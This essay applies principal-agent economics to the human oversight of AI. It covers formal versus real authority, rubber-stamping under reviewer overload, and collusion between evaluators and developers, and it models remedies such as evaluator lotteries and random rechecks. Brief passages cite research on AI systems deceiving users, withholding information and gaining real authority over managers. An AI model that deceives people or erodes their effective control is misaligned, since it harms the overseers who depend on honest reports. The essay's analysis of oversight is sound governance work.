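# Delegated Human Oversight of AI Systems and the Gap Between Formal and Real Authority

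## What it means to oversee AI through a delegated body

In delegated oversight, people who cannot monitor an activity themselves leave it to someone else. Shareholders rely on boards of directors in this way, and patients rely on medical licensing boards. Few people can examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system or the company that built it, so the public now relies on boards, testers and regulators to do so. A long-standing weakness of this arrangement is that a body can hold the right to decide and still have little influence over what happens.

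A village school illustrates delegated oversight. Parents want their children to learn to read, but they cannot sit in the classroom all day, and many could not judge a reading lesson if they did, so they rely on a teacher. Economists call the parents the principal, meaning the person or group on whose behalf something is done. The teacher is the agent, who acts for the principal and knows more about the work. She knows how many days she missed and which children have fallen behind, and the parents mostly don't. Suppose the village elects a school committee that can legally inspect the attendance register and refuse to renew the teacher's contract. The committee is an oversight body, a person or group that a principal assigns to watch and correct an agent.

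Suppose the committee meets twice a year in the headteacher's office, and the headteacher supplies the register. The members read it, find nothing odd and sign. The committee formally decides whether the teacher stays, but the headteacher makes the decision in practice, and nobody has broken a rule. Members can also act dishonestly, because the committee is an agent of the parents but has interests of its own. A member who knows about the missed days and keeps quiet in return for a favour is colluding. Collusion means that an overseer hides what he found in exchange for a benefit from the overseen, such as money, future contracts or goodwill.

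### Formal and real authority

The standard terms for the gap between the committee's rights and its influence come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, which a law, a charter or a contract can confer. Real authority is effective control over what people decide and do. The paper's example is a company in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose. Much of the real authority rests with the people who know the projects, even though the formal rights run from the top down.

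Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without the knowledge needed to judge it. Aghion and Tirole treat it as a sensible choice for a superior who knows little. If she overrules a well-informed subordinate, she may pick something worse, so she does better to approve the proposal as long as their aims are close enough. Economists call this closeness congruence, meaning how likely it is that the option the subordinate prefers also serves the superior. A weak oversight body that gains more rights but no more knowledge may therefore go on rubber-stamping.

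A body can also lose real authority over AI after it has done its job properly. *Board Oversight of AI*, a short opinion piece by Erpenbach about company boards, describes how this can happen. A company approves a tool as an aid to decisions, but staff come to defer to it, and the person who should check its output signs off as a formality. A company may also adopt a model to summarise documents and later use it to rank them, or the supplier may update the model while the approval on file still refers to the old version. In each case the paperwork is in order, but it no longer matches the AI or how the company uses it. Erpenbach gives no figures for how often this happens, so the piece is best read as a description of a risk.

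### The two layers of agency in AI

Overseeing AI means watching at least two agents, rather than one as in the school. The AI system acts for its developer or user, and the developer in turn is answerable to the public.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. In one of his examples, a user tells such a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the type of marketing, so the system has to decide such details itself, much as a human employee would. "Agent" here has its economic meaning. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the law deals with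 the people and companies involved rather than the program.

A human agent may depart from what the principal wants because they prefer leisure or perks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an artificial agent has no interests of its own and departs for two other reasons. First, nobody can specify an objective completely, so a system told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Second, the system acts on information the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page. Kolt, by contrast, points to limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue something like self-interest, and to research in which they deceive users or withhold information. The claim that such systems have no interests seems too strong to base oversight on. Checking outputs has a fair chance of catching a misread instruction but a much poorer chance of catching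 deception.

Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 paper divides the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still differ from those the principal would have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this to permissions. When an AI system is allowed to do more without asking, its principal spends less on review but stands to lose more from bad actions. An oversight body is one form of spending on monitoring.

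Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies that use algorithms to make decisions about jobs, housing, education or credit are agents of the public. Their argument is partly legal, because anti-discrimination and consumer law already give these companies duties toward the public. It is also about information, because the company knows what compromises it made in designing the system, while the public sees only the results. The point about information applies easily to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The legal point applies to them only as far as a law or the company's own charter imposes such duties, and Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that the proper scope of those duties is disputed even in their own fields.

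Their opening example shows why an overseer has to look at both layers. Amazon built a system to screen job applicants' CVs, with the promise of more neutral hiring, and trained it on the company's own past hiring data. The system disadvantaged women. Bias that had come from people's decisions about individual applicants now came from a design choice about data. Someone who reviewed the system's decisions one by one could easily have missed it, because the discretion had moved to whoever designs or buys the system.

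### Oversight and control

People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticize AI regulation for doing the same. To distinguish the two, they draw on research on company boards, which in 1981 defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight means watching what others do, with or without stepping in. For example, a safety officer who can shut down a plant has control, while a newspaper reader who follows the company's accidents is just watching.

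Manheim and Homewood then make their own distinction, based on timing and level. Control consists of operational measures before or during a system's use, while oversight comes afterwards or belongs to governance. This distinction is useful to engineers who must document their safeguards, but the older definition works better for questions about authority because it concerns what a body can do. Under either definition, oversight that aims to prevent harm needs control somewhere. For example, testers who find a dangerous flaw before release can't prevent harm if nobody can hold the release.

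Control is not quite real authority. A reviewer who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it can terminate an action, yet the system still determines what happens. Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the one indispensable part of oversight. They describe jobs in which a person merely approves a decision that a computer has already made, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". They also observe that documents can describe a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line either as an outside check or as part of the line. The inspector does the same work either way, so an organisation chart is weak evidence of who has authority.

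### The bodies that oversee AI

Several kinds of body now do this work, with very different powers:

- Company boards can appoint and dismiss the chief executive and refuse to approve major decisions. Some AI companies add a trust, a separate group of people whose main power is usually to choose some of the directors.
- Advisory panels can recommend. The company remains free to ignore them, unless it has promised in advance to follow them on some narrow class of decisions.
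- Outside evaluators, organisations independent of the developer, can test its models or safeguards and report what they find, generally with access that the developer grants. Auditors can compare a company's conduct with a written standard and give an opinion on it.
- Public authorities can use whatever powers a statute gives them, which may include demanding documents, imposing fines or keeping a product off the market. Some public institutes have no such powers and test models by agreement, much as private evaluators do.
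- Individual reviewers can approve, change or reject single outputs of an AI system. The European Union's AI Act prescribes human oversight of this sort for certain uses.

An oversight body's strength is better judged by its information rights, sanctions and default rule than by its title. An information right is an enforceable claim to see documents, systems or staff without the consent of those being overseen. A sanction is a penalty the body can impose, such as withholding pay, issuing a fine, blocking a release or dismissing someone. The default rule determines what happens if the body does nothing. A panel that must approve a project before it can proceed is in a much stronger position than one that must object to stop it, even if both have the same members and budget.

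### Why principals cannot observe for themselves

People hire an agent largely because the agent knows things they don't, so, as Kolt notes, the gap in skill that makes delegation worthwhile also makes the agent's work hard to check. A company may be unable to tell, for example, whether an outside engineer met the safety standards. An employer also knows less than a job candidate about the candidate's abilities, which leads to the problem economists call adverse selection. After hiring, the employer cannot see everything the new employee does, which leads to moral hazard. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) finds both problems in AI and adds that even developers do not understand the internal processes of the models they put to work. The public therefore relies on companies that only partly understand their own systems.

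*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) rejects the objection that software, unlike a person, can be fully inspected. A language model may hold information relevant to its task in a form that nobody can read from its parameters, and viewing its internal states would not reliably reveal its intent. Monitoring also costs money, so gaps would persist even if full inspection were possible in principle. The argument rests partly on plausibility, and better tools for reading models' internals could weaken it.

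Secrecy is a different sort of obstacle because someone chooses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers' information about their products "remains largely proprietary" and that commercial considerations make it hard for them to share risk assessments. Some of this secrecy is justified, since competitors could copy a design and applicants could game a published scoring rule. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure can expose a company to liability and embarrassment and reduce its discretion, while most of the benefit goes to the public, so companies have a motive to exaggerate the danger of disclosure. One remedy they mention is to disclose to an oversight body rather than to everyone. This is a strong argument for having such bodies, but it assumes that the body will use what it learns well, a problem they set aside as a complex governance issue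 of its own.

Even if the public had both expertise and access, the speed and volume of AI activity would still make oversight difficult. Developers can copy a trained system as often as they like, and a single platform can interact with billions of people. Kolt expects highly capable AI agents to be costly to monitor for this reason. He also cites a problem that other legal scholars have called tautological, which is that people must check the performance of systems meant to outperform them. Some actions are over before anyone could react, and Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection. They add that more time would not always help much, since even active developers of a complex program often don't understand what a change to its code will do. Researchers are trying to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which could handle the volume. Kolt calls this promising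 but potentially perilous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the systems they monitor.

An oversight body can reduce these obstacles by hiring experts, signing confidentiality agreements and working full time. But it will usually still know less than the developer, and the public now has to monitor the body as well.

### Why evidence from schools and villages matters

Researchers have run randomized trials on local oversight bodies in several countries, including the village education committees of Uttar Pradesh in India. In a randomized trial, researchers assign a measure by lot so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the measure. Schools, clinics and local public works suit this method because there are thousands of them, many have committees or inspectors with formal powers, and the results can be counted, such as whether the teacher came, whether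 the child can read a paragraph, and how much money went missing. Nobody can run a comparable trial on a few dozen leading AI developers, giving half of them a powerful board by lot and comparing the results ten years later.

The comparison is limited because a parent can see whether a teacher is in the classroom, while overseers cannot observe an AI model so directly. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of any effect on AI safety from the size of an effect on reading scores. But AI oversight may succeed and fail in the same pattern as other cases where people receive formal power over those whose work they know little about. For individual reviewers, the comparison is partly unnecessary because researchers can experiment directly on people who check AI outputs.

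Different kinds of evidence also support different kinds of claim. Economic theory can explain how overseers would behave under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. A trial can establish that a measure caused a change in one place and with one set of people. Observational studies compare many places and find patterns, such as whether schools with more autonomy do better, but places with strong oversight bodies tend to differ in other ways too. Case reports show what can happen. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023 and he was back within days, which shows that a board's power to dismiss can fail in practice. Even a collection of such cases would not give a rate of failure, because newspapers report dramatic clashes and not years of quiet rubber-stamping.

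## The economic theory of formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's model explains how someone with the full right to reject proposals can end up approving almost all of them. In the model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent makes proposals, as with a board and its managers or a thesis advisor and a student. When the model is applied to AI oversight, the oversight body is the principal and the developer is the agent, even though the body is itself an agent of the public. As in the paper, the principal is "she" and the agent is "he".

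### How the model works

The principal and the agent can carry out one project or none. They have at least three projects to choose from, which all look alike to both of them at the start. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as perks or a better career. Doing nothing brings them both zero. Some projects are so bad that picking a project at random would be worse than doing nothing.

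The principal's favourite project gives her a profit B, and the agent's favourite gives him a benefit b. She gets αB on average from his favourite, and he gets βb on average from hers. The numbers α and β are at most 1 and measure congruence. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that the principal and the agent prefer the same one.

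Finding out what the projects are worth takes effort. The principal's effort E is also the probability that she learns everything about them, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent's effort e works the same way. Their costs, g_P(E) and g_A(e), rise more and more steeply. The agent then recommends a project and the principal decides. His pay is fixed, so only the private benefit motivates him. Their payoffs are:

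u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

With probability E the principal is informed, chooses her favourite project and earns B. With probability 1 − E she is uninformed, and if the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation of his own favourite, which earns her αB on average. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The last term is the disutility of her effort. The agent's payoff has the same structure, except that he gets βb when she chooses and b when she accepts his recommendation.

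An uninformed principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposal, even though she knows he is recommending what suits him, because her alternatives pay less. A random choice would lose her money and doing nothing would earn her zero, while his proposal earns her αB, which is positive.

Each of them adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

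The right-hand sides are the marginal costs of effort. Under the first condition, the principal checks less when the agent is diligent (high e) or when she can trust him (high α), because she would do fairly well without checking. Under the second, the agent works less when she checks more, because his knowledge gets him his favourite project only when she has no knowledge of her own.

The agent can also be an AI system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to managers who take advice from AI. It concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off.

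### What overload does

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Let B = b = 1 and α = 0.6, with costs g_A = 0.625e² for the agent and g_P = cE²/2 for the principal, where c scales her cost of attention. The agent's condition becomes e = 0.8(1 − E), and substituting this into the principal's condition gives E = 0.52/(c − 0.48). Now suppose she takes on so many other duties that c rises from 2 to 8.

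| | Normal load (c = 2) | Overload (c = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's effort, E | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Agent's effort, e | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Share of adopted projects that the principal chose herself | 50% | 9% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The principal's formal right is the same in both columns, but she has lost most of her control. She is also slightly better off, because the agent works harder once he knows she will rarely overrule him.

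Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best to give a manager more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable. The same logic can favour giving the agent the right to decide. If β is also 0.6, the principal with a normal load would earn 0.46 by giving the right away and 0.43 by keeping it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something like this overload at a mid-sized software company that uses AI to write code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer. Colleagues normally review such changes before they go into the product. By April 2026, the volume of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each roughly doubled. The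 share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, which fits the comfortable result in the table. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read the code. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. Still, developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported that the extra load can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review did not find it easier to keep up.

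Overload can undermine human oversight even when the AI is no cleverer than its overseers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### Urgency, several principals and reputation

Urgency, like overload, gives the agent more real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the principal can start investigating only after the agent has made his proposal, and she loses a day's profit for each day she investigates. The shorter the useful life of the product, the sooner she gives up and approves. If α, the probability that the agent's preferred project also suits her, is high enough, she doesn't investigate at all. Company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually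 have to approve it for lack of time. An agent whose project wouldn't suit the principal may have a reason to propose it late, although a suspicious principal could treat the lateness as a warning.

Adding overseers can help or hurt. If several principals share the profit equally, each does all the work of her own checking but gets only a fraction of the gain, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. If the effort required rises as it does in the example, total checking falls. Total checking rises if each principal can do a little easily but can't do much more however hard she tries. For instance, if five principals each have an independent 20% chance of finding the facts without effort, the chance that at least one does is 67%.

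Principals may also want different things. If each has a veto, conflict between them makes a veto more likely and gives each more reason to investigate for herself. If they decide as a group, the agent may be able to play them off against each other. A developer that answers to several authorities could face either situation, depending on whether each authority can block a release alone.

Reputation gives a principal a good reason not to use her right to overrule agents. If she deals with many agents over time and wants them to keep looking for good projects, she may let small disagreements pass and overrule only proposals that would seriously harm her interests. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows what she is approving. An outsider who sees only a long run of approvals can't easily tell the two apart, so real authority is hard to measure.

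Better performance measurement also shifts real authority to the agent. If the principal can see profits and pay the agent based on them, the agent has more reason to find good projects and the principal has less reason to check. With a large enough bonus, the agent recommends the principal's favourite project instead of his own. Paying for results works well where they are visible soon, but a rare accident may not show up in any measure for years.

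### When an unwanted project does harm

The overload example is reassuring because the basic model assumes that the agent's favourite project is never bad for the principal, only less good than her own. Aghion and Tirole don't work through the example with harmful projects, so what follows extends their model.

Suppose that with probability α the agent proposes the project the principal wants, which gives her a benefit B, and that otherwise the project does her harm L. Her expected gain from approving it blindly is αB − (1 − α)L, so blind approval is worthwhile only if L < αB/(1 − α). At α = 0.6, L must be below 1.5B. The limit rises with α, but at α = 0.99 it is still only 99B, so she shouldn't blindly approve even a very trustworthy agent's proposals if a bad project could do a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good.

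Overload starts to reduce the principal's payoff well before L reaches the limit. With L = 1, the principal in the example should still approve proposals she hasn't examined, but the same increase in her workload now cuts her payoff from 0.30 to 0.19. The agent still works harder when she is busy, but some of his extra proposals are harmful.

Above the limit, a principal who knows nothing should refuse. But a busy committee may do nothing, or the rules may require it to give reasons for an objection. In either case, the default rule decides whether the project goes ahead. Suppose L = 2 and the overloaded principal acts only on projects she has examined. Her payoff is −0.06 if projects go ahead unless she objects, and 0.06 if they need her approval.

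If unwanted projects are harmless, however, stopping by default cuts the overloaded principal's payoff from 0.47 to 0.06, because the agent has no reason to look for projects when its unexamined proposals never go through. The better default therefore depends on how large L is compared with B and how far the overseer can trust the agent. People who disagree about whether AI developers should need permission before a release often disagree about these quantities, and their values have to come from outside the model.

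### Demanding proof

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a better use of the right to refuse. In their example, one of the three projects worth knowing about would lose the principal money, and information is "hard", meaning that she can verify whatever the agent shows her. She can rule out the harmful project without doing any research herself by refusing to approve anything until the agent shows her which one it is. She still doesn't know which of the other two she would prefer, so she accepts his choice between them.

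This is probably the paper's most useful result for an oversight body with a small staff. Such a body can't hope to know as much as the developer, but it may be able to withhold approval until the developer provides evidence. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI research, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for the most advanced AI that makes continued development depend on such a demonstration.

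The method works only to the extent that the agent can prove its claims. If information is "soft", meaning the principal can't verify it, the agent's assurance is only a suggestion. A developer can prove that it ran a particular test and what the result was, but proving that a model will behave well in untested situations is much harder. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate a recommendation. The AI's explanations and confidence scores don't meet this standard by themselves, because they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

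### Initiative and monitoring

In Aghion and Tirole's model, more checking makes the agent work less. They contrast this with monitoring models, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling company money, and more checking clearly improves behaviour. In an initiative model, nobody knows at the start which project is best, and the principal wants the agent to find out.

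Getting a teacher to attend class is a monitoring problem, because everyone agrees that she should be there, whereas getting her to find a better way to teach reading is an initiative problem. If the headteacher overrules every new idea, the teacher will soon stop proposing them, but inspecting the attendance register won't make her miss more days.

AI oversight involves both monitoring and initiative. Whether a developer ran the tests it had promised or reported a serious incident is a monitoring question, and more inspection should help. What to build next and which safeguards suit a new capability are closer to initiative questions. Oversight that discourages initiative may still benefit the public if the developer's favourite projects are often harmful, since the developer will put less effort into finding them. Lost initiative is more worrying in safety research, where overseers depend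 on the developer to look for problems that the overseers don't know how to find.

Writing a standard in advance turns part of an initiative problem into a monitoring problem, but the standard covers only what its writers foresaw. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk behind it. Written standards still seem worthwhile where they are possible, because checking clearly improves behaviour in monitoring problems.

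### Stopping a project afterwards

A principal can let the agent start without prior approval but keep the right to stop him later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. In their version, stopping a project that has already begun is expensive, so the principal does it only when a lot is at stake and lets less disappointing projects continue. The agent has more freedom than if he needed permission, but less than if nobody could overrule him. Presidential impeachment and takeovers that replace a company's management are examples.

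The right to stop a project is therefore worth less the more it costs to stop. With AI, this cost probably rises over time as customers come to rely on a product and staff build other work on it. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back at any price. Stopping also doesn't undo harm that has already happened, so the right to stop a project later protects reasonably well against damage that builds up slowly but poorly against sudden damage.

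### Delegating to an intermediary

A principal may also give her right to decide to someone whose aims lie between hers and the agent's. Company owners, for example, let managers decide about layoffs and discipline. Aghion and Tirole see the managers' partial sympathy with the staff as an advantage because it limits how badly the staff can expect to fare, which makes them more willing to join the company and show initiative. The owners also lose less control than if the staff decided for themselves.

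An oversight body is an intermediary of this kind. By this argument, a trust or board whose members understand the developer's point of view isn't necessarily a failure, because the developer may cooperate with it more readily. But the argument assumes that the members honestly pursue their own in-between aims, and leaves out collusion.

### When the agent keeps quiet

The agent often knows something at the start that would make the principal's investigation easier, such as which projects aren't worth her time. If he tells her, she is more likely to become informed. If she becomes informed, she chooses her own favourite project and he expects βb. If she doesn't, he expects eb, because he gets his way whenever he is informed himself. He therefore keeps quiet when β < e.

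In the overload example with β = 0.6, the agent's effort e rises from 0.53 to 0.74 as the principal gets busier. He gains by helping her a little when her load is normal, but once she is overloaded, he is better off if she stays uninformed. She is therefore less likely to get his help when she most needs it.

An agent who holds the formal right to decide can share information without worrying that the principal will use it to overrule him. In the basic model, he always benefits when she is better informed. This suggests an unwelcome trade-off for AI oversight, since a developer may talk openly to an adviser but become guarded when the same person gains a veto. Aghion and Tirole also find exceptions, in which a subordinate shares more than an independent agent because the subordinate trusts his superior and the independent agent doesn't make the effort.

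The result also assumes that nobody can oblige the agent to share what he knows. An enforceable information right lets the overseer do so, at least for documents and systems the overseer knows to ask for. A veto gives the developer a reason to stop volunteering information, so a body that receives one should probably get information rights at the same time.

### A laboratory test

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a card game. The 504 players, including those in later control experiments, were mostly students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, one paid the agent 40, and 33 paid nothing.

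The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick a card or hand it to the agent. Both then privately chose an effort between 0 and 100, which was their percentage chance of seeing what every card was worth. Each extra unit of effort cost more points than the last. The player without the right then recommended a card, and the player with it chose one. The main version ran for ten rounds with changing partners.

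The game had four versions, in which each player earned either 20 or 35 points from the other's favourite card. The theory predicted that principals would always keep the right to decide if the agent's favourite card earned them 20 points, and always give it away if the card earned them 35.

Players who had the right to decide but didn't know what the cards showed rubber-stamped the other player's recommendation almost exactly as often as predicted. Principals did so 94.1% of the time and agents 96.5%. Informed principals always chose their own favourite. Informed players who made recommendations also acted in their own interest, recommending their own favourite in about 93% of cases.

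The predictions about delegation were less accurate. Where principals should never have delegated the decision right, they did so in 16.3% and 13.9% of rounds in the two versions. Where they should always have delegated it, they did so in only 35.5% and 42.7% of rounds, although those who delegated earned 30.4% and 44.5% more on average. Practice didn't solve the problem, since in a separate 50-round game with an even larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

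One reason seems to be that people dislike being overruled. Principals who had given up the right to choose, found their own favourite card and then watched the agent choose his were less likely to give up that right again. In another comparison, principals handed over the right in 67.1% of rounds when nobody could overrule them afterwards and in 41.3% when the agent could, even though handing it over was more profitable in the second case. Fehr and colleagues think regret explains much of this, because a principal whose card isn't chosen knows she could have had it if she had kept the right.

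Holding the decision right also changed how hard people worked. In the version where each player earned 20 points from the other's favourite, principals who kept the right chose an average effort of 66, where the theory predicted 55. Their agents chose an average of 14, where it predicted 25. Across the four versions, between 28.5% and 50.3% of agents' effort choices as subordinates were zero, although the first five units of effort cost only 0.06 points. So a decision right may make overseers more diligent than the theory predicts, and people who can only recommend may hardly try. If so, that is a reason to give an advisory panel something to decide. But this is weak evidence about professionals, because the players were students who took part for about an hour and earned an average of 33.5 Swiss francs.

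The game also made blind approval fairly safe, because no card had a negative value and recommenders who hadn't seen the cards nearly always chose the face-up one, which paid both players. The experiment supports Aghion and Tirole's account of why people rubber-stamp proposals when a bad one would only disappoint them, but it didn't test whether they would stop if a bad one could do serious harm.

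## The economic theory of overseers who may side with the overseen

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the person who investigates also loses from a bad decision. In AI oversight, these are usually different people, so an evaluator, auditor or board member who finds a serious fault may gain by keeping quiet about it.

Tirole had already studied this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an overseer sits between the principal and the agent and sometimes finds evidence about the agent, which he can hide but can't forge. The agent may pay him to hide it. The principal knows this, so she has to set the overseer's pay to make reporting the evidence at least as good for him as taking the bribe.

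### The honesty condition

Let R be what the agent gains if the evidence stays hidden. He would give up anything up to R for the overseer's silence, but much of it may be lost on the way, because people have to disguise bribes and a favour is often worth less to the recipient than it costs the giver. Let k be the fraction that gets through. The most the overseer can earn by keeping quiet is kR, so he reports honestly if

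value of reporting to the overseer ≥ kR

Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, attributes the version with k to a 1992 paper by Tirole. The 1986 original did not include the losses that k represents and relied on both the overseer and the agent disliking risk. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) connects the two versions by deriving the losses from the overseer's dislike of risk. The losses then depend on how much is at stake, so a fixed k is a simplification.

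In an invented example, an AI developer gains $10 million by hiding a fault because it can release its model on time. It can reward the evaluator with future contracts, but each dollar of contracts is worth only 20 cents to the evaluator, which has to do the work. Honest reporting must therefore be worth at least $2 million to the evaluator to prevent such a deal. If it were worth only $1.5 million, the developer could offer $8 million in contracts, which would be worth $1.6 million to the evaluator, and both would gain.

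The $2 million needn't be a bonus, since a reputation for honesty and professional pride also count towards it. The bribe can be informal too, since an evaluator may expect that a mild report will bring more work. But the model assumes that both sides keep to the deal. A developer that won't need the evaluator again could take the clean report and break its promise, so collusion is more likely in long relationships.

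Baliga's presentation also lets us calculate what an overseer is worth. Suppose a school needs a new roof, which will cost the builder either $60,000 or $100,000 with equal probability. Only the builder knows which. Without an inspector, the school must offer $100,000 to be sure of getting its roof. If the job costs $60,000, an inspector has a 50% chance of finding proof, and the school can then pay the builder only that amount. The builder would give up to $40,000 to suppress the proof, so with k = 0.2 the school must pay the inspector $8,000 for it. After that payment, the school saves $32,000 in a quarter of cases, or $8,000 on average.

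In general, the average saving is pα(1 − k)R, where p is the chance that there is something to find and α is now the chance that the overseer finds it when it is there. When k = 1, the saving is zero because an honest report costs the school as much as it saves.

This bleak result depends on the principal gaining only what the agent loses. With a dangerous AI model, the public can gain far more than the developer loses. If hiding a fault is worth $10 million to the developer, but the fault would cost the public $100 million, it is worth paying the evaluator even the full $10 million to report it. However, it is difficult to find someone to pay on the public's behalf.

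### Rewards, fines and second opinions

Paying the overseer for findings is the most direct remedy, but it works only if the overseer looks for them. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's 1986 model to deals in which the agent pays the overseer to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply.

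The reward for finding a fault must be larger when looking for one is costly. Suppose the evaluator has a one in ten chance of finding a fault, nobody knows in advance whether there is one, and looking costs the evaluator $300,000. Preventing the search is worth $1 million to the developer on average, and $200,000 of that can reach the evaluator through a deal not to look. Because the evaluator would earn the reward only one time in ten, it has to be $5 million to cover both the $300,000 and the $200,000. If looking were free, $2 million would again be enough. A deal not to look can also be hard to recognise, because a narrow scope or a short testing period has much the same effect and may have an innocent explanation.

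Heavier fines on the developer can make collusion with its overseer harder to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use auditors to check on a manager. The audits are imperfect, which makes collusion possible. In the model, a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he is willing to offer, and so raises the cost of keeping the auditor honest. Maximum deterrence isn't the best policy, even if punishments have no upper limit and audits are free. But weak penalties don't work either, because auditors are useful only if the manager's liability is high.

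The following table applies this and two other changes to the AI example.

| Situation | Developer's expected gain from hiding the fault | Fraction that reaches the evaluator | Smallest reward that ensures honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 million | 1/5 | $2 million |
| A reported fault also brings a $20 million fine | $30 million | 1/5 | $6 million |
| A lottery assigns the evaluator | $10 million | 1/20 | $0.5 million |
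| Outsiders recheck a quarter of clean reports | $7.5 million | 1/5 | $0.5 million |

The fine in the second row makes honesty more expensive because only a report triggers it. Liability for accidents has the opposite effect, since a developer that hides a fault risks having to pay for the harm. This supports penalising harm and concealment more heavily than faults revealed before they cause harm, at least if the developer could afford to pay for an accident.

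The last row uses a second overseer. Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but don't collude. One way to combine them is to rely on the internal auditor and have an external one recheck a random sample of reports. The sample needs to include only clean reports, since an overseer can hide a fault but can't forge one. The table assumes that a recheck always finds what the evaluator hid, that the evaluator then loses $4 million, and that the developer ends up as it would have after an honest report.

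Rechecks can cost more than they save in rewards. If each recheck costs $1 million, the savings from the smaller reward cover the rechecks only if the evaluator finds a fault in more than one evaluation in seven, although rechecks might also catch honest mistakes. A small non-profit evaluator may not have $4 million to lose.

The distinction between internal and external auditors assumes that external auditors can't be bought. By that standard, a developer's safety team is an internal auditor. An outside evaluator is also internal if it needs the developer's permission to test its models and hopes for more work, which is why it matters who pays AI evaluators.

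### Random assignment, rotation and publicity

Assigning evaluators by lottery and paying them from a common fund would lower k, because a developer that doesn't choose its evaluator can't promise it future contracts. Researchers tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, along with other changes. The table assumes a twentieth of the developer's spending still gets through in other ways, such as jobs for the evaluator's staff. The lottery also works only if there are enough competent evaluators. If only three organisations can test the most advanced models, each will expect to meet the same developer again, and the lottery may pick the one that knows least about the system.

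Rotation replaces the overseer after a fixed period, which leaves less time to return favours but also means the new overseer doesn't know the agent's work. In the roof example, cutting k from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the inspector's value by an eighth, but that gain is lost if the new inspector is 12% less likely to find proof. So rotation seems a poor choice if the principal already pays enough to keep the overseer honest. It is more likely to be worthwhile if she can't, because a lower k may then be enough to get a fault reported that would otherwise stay hidden.

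Publishing reports lets outsiders notice when later evidence contradicts a clean report, which makes concealment riskier for the overseer. But a bad report hurts the developer more when customers and investors can read it, so R rises too, as it does with a fine. Readers also see only what the overseer chose to include.

### When the overseer can't prove what he found

An overseer's findings may be soft, like an evaluator's judgement that a model would deceive users in a new situation. If the principal pays for soft findings, the overseer can invent them.

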